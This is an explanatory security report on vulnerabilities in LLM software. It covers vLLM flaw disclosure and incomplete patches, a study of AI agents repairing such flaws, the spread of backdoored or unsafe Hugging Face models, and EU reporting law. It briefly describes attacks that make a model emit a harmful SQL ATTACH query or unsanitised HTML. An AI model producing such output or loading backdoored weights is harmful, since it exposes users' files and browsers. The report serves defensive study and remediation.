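The CVE number existed for 41 days before the advisory appeared. The main databases listed the flaw less than five hours after that. Red Hat (2025) opened its tracking entry 39 minutes after the CVE record appeared.

The flaw's severity rating varies by source. GCVE lists a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.3 from GitHub and a CVSS 3.1 score of 6.5 from NVD. Red Hat rates the flaw moderate. An operator who acts only on "high" vulnerabilities might therefore hurry or wait, depending on which database they check.

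A vendor can tell its customers which of its products contain the vulnerable code, but vLLM's maintainers don't have that information. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-9540*, a notice about a different vLLM flaw, lists three affected products, gives the company's own severity rating and suggests firewall rules. For CVE-2025-62372, Red Hat's status file of June 2026 listed eight product entries as fixed and 23 as affected. The December release was probably one of the fixes, since Aqua Security links builds of version 3.2.5 to this CVE.

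The longest delay was in the Python package database, where OSV's entry of the same title (2026) appeared 229 days after the advisory. The entry for another vLLM flaw, OSV's *vLLM vulnerable to DoS via large Chat Completion or Tokenization requests* (2026), was published in the same second, so someone probably imported a batch of old advisories. Tools that read GitHub's database could have warned users on the first day, because GitHub's entry already named the package and its affected versions. Tools that relied only on the Python database would have missed the flaw for more than seven months. Maintainers can check each database a week after publishing an advisory and ask for any missing entry to be added.

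Users who read only the release notes could easily have missed the fix. The notes copied in *github vllm-project/vllm v0.11.1* cover 1,456 commits from 449 contributors, and none of the five highlights mentions security. vLLM's maintainers were clearer about a later version, 0.15.1, which they described as a patch release with security fixes, according to *pypi vllm 0.15.1*.

Other projects also kept using old versions. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 25.11*, the notes for a November container image, lists vLLM 0.11.0, an affected version. NVIDIA may have added the fix without changing the version number, so users would have to ask whether the image includes it. Apache Beam, a data-processing project, still specified vLLM 0.10.1.1 when an automated tool proposed updating it to 0.20.0, as Apache Beam's *dependabot[bot] opened a new pull request, #38330* records.

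### A fix that switched the feature off

The repair in 0.11.1 was also incomplete. The CVE record links it to a code change that vLLM's maintainers used for a second flaw, CVE-2025-62164, in a feature that accepts embeddings in place of a text prompt. In their advisory, the maintainers (vLLM, 2025) warned that crafted input could corrupt the server's memory and perhaps let an attacker run code. The input used a sparse tensor, which stores only selected numbers and their positions, and PyTorch doesn't check by default that those positions are valid.

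The security company Miggo examined the code change and found that it turned prompt embeddings off by default and put image embeddings behind a similar switch, `--enable-mm-embeds`, but didn't add the missing check. This was a sensible emergency measure, because most operators probably didn't need either feature. But an operator who turned one back on could be vulnerable again, even on a version listed as patched in the advisory.

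vLLM's maintainers acknowledged this in January 2026. In a new advisory on GitHub, they described the image-embedding crash again and wrote that the earlier resolution "didn't fix the root cause". They gave 0.14.0 as the patched version, but ended the affected range at 0.11.1. An operator running 0.12 or 0.13 would have found that version in neither category.

vLLM's maintainers made a similar mistake in the follow-up to the memory flaw, *Missing validation of multimodal embeddings leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2026), dated 8 January. It gives 0.13.0 as the patched version but lists only releases before 0.11.1 as affected. A scanner using that range would have marked 0.12 as unaffected, even if the operator had turned the feature on. NVD gives the correct range, all releases before 0.13.0, in its entry for a new identifier, CVE-2026-56340. That identifier was not public until 20 June,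 according to stack.watch's *vLLM 0.10.2-0.12.x Missing Sparse Tensor Validation, Potential DoS* (2026).

The maintainers could have avoided the confusion by describing 0.11.1 as a mitigation, telling operators to leave the features off, and keeping the advisory open until they had added the missing checks.

A wider search for mismatched dimensions might also have found a second crash, published seven weeks after the first and described in GCVE's *vLLM is vulnerable to DoS in Idefics3 vision models* (2026). A single-pixel image caused a size mismatch in one family of vision models, and the resulting error stopped the whole server. The maintainers fixed it in version 0.12.0. The two flaws are in different code, but with both, one client's badly shaped data could stop the service for everyone. If the server rejected the faulty request and kept serving the others, similar undiscovered flaws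 would do less damage.

### How well AI agents repair these flaws

Maintainers with a backlog may want an AI agent to write the repairs. Ma and colleagues tested this approach on the 116 vulnerabilities they had identified as related to language models. Of these, 41 require the model to act, and 75 are conventional flaws in the same kind of software.

The researchers tested all 20 combinations of five repair tools and four models. Each combination received a description of the flaw that didn't reveal the official fix. A repair counted as successful only if the program still built, every attack in the tests failed, and normal functions still worked. The researchers wrote several variations of each attack, so a repair that blocked only the original example would fail.

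On average, the combinations repaired 36.6% of the conventional flaws and 25.8% of those that involve a model's actions. The averages hide large differences between models, as the results for the oldest model and for one of the stronger ones show:

| Repair tool | GPT-4o, conventional | GPT-4o, model involved | GPT-5.2-Codex, conventional | GPT-5.2-Codex, model involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 17% | 7% | 56% | 54% |
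| SWE-agent | 21% | 7% | 49% | 46% |
| Aider | 21% | 12% | 45% | 27% |
| AutoCodeRover | 20% | 14% | 44% | 31% |
| Agentless | 18% | 9% | 24% | 23% |

AutoCodeRover and Agentless work only on Python projects, so they tried to fix fewer flaws. Without GPT-4o, the averages rise to about 42% and 31%. The strongest models of autumn 2026 are not among the four tested, so the results probably understate what current agents can do.

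It is less certain that a model's involvement makes a flaw harder to repair. The difference in repair success remained when the researchers controlled separately for programming language, severity, year or repair tool. When they controlled for everything together, the odds of success were about 22% lower, but they don't report whether that result was statistically significant. The official fixes for these flaws were longer, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14, which may partly explain the difference.

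Agents did best on flaws where a program parses a model's output, for example to read its requests to use tools. Their success rate averaged about 55%, but this category contains only three flaws. The average was about 34% for the 20 flaws where a program executes code written by a model. Agents did worst on the four flaws where a web page displays a model's output. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the agent repaired none of them. Small differences between categories mean little, because two of the categories contain so few flaws and because the published counts by category don't add up to the total in four of the 20 combinations.

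Of the failed repair attempts that produced a patch, 72% passed either the security tests or the tests of normal use, but not both. These patches more often still allowed an attack than broke a normal function. Ma and colleagues describe an example of each.

LlamaIndex, a library that connects language models to data, ran database queries written by a model. An attacker could get the model to write a query containing `ATTACH`, a command in the database program SQLite that can create files. The agent's fix blocked queries containing dangerous words, so a harmless query that used "attach" as a name also failed. The developers' fix used a permission mechanism in SQLite to block the `ATTACH` operation itself, so harmless queries still worked whatever words they contained.

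ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, displayed HTML from a model without cleaning it, so an attacker could run a script in another user's browser. The agent cleaned messages in the usual processing step, which stopped three versions of the attack, but a message that already had a certain wrapper skipped that step and still got through. The developers restored the cleaning at the point of display, which every message passes through.

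In both cases, the agent filtered text early on, while the developers put the control where the harm would occur. A maintainer reviewing an AI-written patch can check whether the same dangerous operation is reachable by another route. The Diffusers maintainers used the same reasoning when they moved their permission check next to the import.

The cost of running an agent is unlikely to decide whether maintainers use one. With OpenHands and GPT-5.2-Codex, a successful repair of a flaw involving a model cost about 51 cents. Checking the patch costs much more. The researchers validated their tests against the official fix, but maintainers with a new flaw have no correct version to compare against and have to write the variations of the attack themselves. An agent can draft the patch and some of the tests, but about half the patches from even the best combination of agent and model would have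 left users exposed or broken something.

### Where flagged models end up

Users can install a repaired library by its new version number, but a model on a hub has no equivalent. Its name can remain in other people's code for years after a scanner has flagged it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) measured how far such models spread, using 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database listed as unsafe in January 2026. The warnings covered code that runs while a model loads, unsafe operations that run later, and backdoors built into a model's architecture.

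The researchers searched GitHub for each model's exact name. They also used the tags in which model makers name their base model, and looked for the flagged names in Hugging Face Spaces.

| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Projects that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
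| Derived models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models with 22,963 downloads |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Of the 419 derived models, 43 had warnings of their own. These totals miss private code, programs that assemble a model's name while running, and derived models whose makers left out the tag. They also include uses that pose little risk. The name that appeared most often, in 976 places, belongs to a tiny model that Hugging Face made for automated tests.

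The most widely used model, apart from test models, was a sentiment classifier by the account lxyuan, which labels text as positive or negative. Its name appeared in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces. Activepieces, a workflow automation project with one of those repositories, used the model in a Hugging Face plug-in and published container images containing that code. People had also fine-tuned the classifier into 24 other models, which account for more than half of all downloads of the derived models in the study. Only four of the 24 had moved to safetensors.

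Nguyen and colleagues studied how developers used the models by turning 1,156 Python files into graphs of program steps and searching for recurring patterns around the model names. In the simplest pattern, a program passes the name straight to a loading function. Other programs first store the name in a variable, pass it through another function, or use it only under some condition, such as one that selects which model to load or checks whether a copy is already on disk. The researchers found no pattern in which a program verified a model's origin or checked its files against a known hash.

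This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon, but it doesn't show that nobody makes them. The method looks for frequent patterns, so it could miss a project with an unusual check. The researchers also removed most text values from the graphs before searching. A pinned revision is a text value, so the search probably couldn't distinguish a program that requested one exact version from one that took the latest.

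### When a flagged model is dangerous

A flagged model can harm the user of a program that mentions it only if the warning is correct, the program loads the model, it loads the flagged file rather than a safetensors copy, and the loader allows the dangerous operation. A scanner checks only the file, and its warnings are often wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues examined how programs loaded 289 of the models. In 553 places, the loading method matched the type of warning and, by their rules, lacked protection. In 272 of these, the program used a function that offers no safeguard. In another 261, the function had a safeguard, but the developer had left it out or turned it off. Separately, programs turned on `trust_remote_code` in 48 places.

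The rules are too strict for some of these cases. The study treats a call to `torch.load` without `weights_only` as unprotected, but that setting has been on by default since PyTorch 2.6. It also includes 16 Keras calls that don't set safe mode explicitly, though safe mode is on by default too. Whether those programs are exposed depends on the installed version and the file format. The study didn't run any of the programs, and it presents the counts as possible exposure rather than confirmed attacks.

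A maintainer who finds a flagged model in a project can determine in a few minutes if it poses a risk by checking whether the code ever loads it, which file and library version it uses, and what the scanner flagged. If a safetensors copy exists, requiring that format is often easier than proving that the pickle file is harmless.

### Withdrawing a model

Publishers can remove a model from a hub, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Those copies may be on laptops, in container images or in derived models under other names. Some users will never see a notice on the hub because their model loader can use a cached copy. Searching for the original file's hash won't find GGUF conversions, because conversion changes the hash.

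Python and JavaScript developers have tools that check their installed packages against published advisories and warn them about known flaws. Nguyen and colleagues found no equivalent for models. They propose putting warnings into shared download functions such as `hf_hub_download`, which many frameworks rely on. Those warnings would reach far more developers than a label on a web page. But they would need to be much more accurate than today's scanner results, and they wouldn't help anyone whose program loads a local copy.

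For a model confirmed to be harmful, the publisher can take these steps:

- Remove the files, but keep the account and repository name, with a notice in their place, so that no stranger can take over the name.
- Deal with old revisions too. A user who pinned one will otherwise keep receiving the harmful files. Removing it makes that user's program fail, which is inconvenient but hard to overlook.
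- Publish the hashes of the affected files, the date they appeared, and a way to recognise the bad behaviour.
- Use the base-model tags to find derived models, and write to their makers. Search for common conversions by name as well, since the tags are incomplete.
- Publish a clean replacement under a clearly different version name, and explain what users of derived models should do.

If the only problem is that scanners flag an old pickle file, deleting the file may do more harm than good. The publisher can add a safetensors version, give users time to switch, and then remove the old file.

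### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union now legally requires some of these notices. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security rules for hardware and software supplied commercially on the EU market. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting rules in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026. Under Article 69, these reporting rules also cover products that were on the market before 11 December 2027.

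Article 14 applies to manufacturers, including companies that develop software and market it under their own name. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must notify a national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared platform. It has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due one month after the fuller notification.

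The duty to report depends on reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration isn't enough. For example, CISA had recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-62372, so a similar flaw with the same record would not require a report.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't cover volunteers who publish a library and earn nothing from it, or people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for. A company that sells a product containing the library is covered, and must report an exploited flaw even if volunteers wrote the faulty code. From December 2027, Article 13 will also require manufacturers to report flaws they find in a component to whoever maintains it, and to share any fix they have written.

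The Act sets lighter rules for open-source software stewards. Article 3 defines them as legal persons, other than manufacturers, that provide sustained support for particular open-source software intended for commercial use. A foundation that maintains a widely used inference server could qualify, but two volunteers without an organisation could not. Under Article 24, a steward must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report exploited vulnerabilities, to the extent that it is involved in developing the software, and severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development. Article 64 exempts stewards from fines.

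On a literal reading, stewards' reporting duty begins in December 2027. Article 14 already applies, but Article 24, which extends it to stewards, isn't among the provisions with an early date. A steward can prepare now by deciding who would send a report within 24 hours.

The Act's reach over model files is less clear. Article 3 defines software as computer code, which plainly includes a loader, an inference server and the Python code in a model repository. Weights are numbers, and the definition doesn't mention them. If a company sells an application with a model inside, the model is part of the product, so an exploited backdoor in its weights could well be reportable. Weights that a research group gives away without any commercial activity would probably fall outside the Act even if they count as software.

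An open-weights model may not count as open source under the Act. The definition requires openly shared source code and a licence that lets people freely use, change and redistribute it, and some model licences restrict use. Under the Act's recitals, hosting software in an open repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market, so a hub doesn't take on a manufacturer's duties for every model its users upload.
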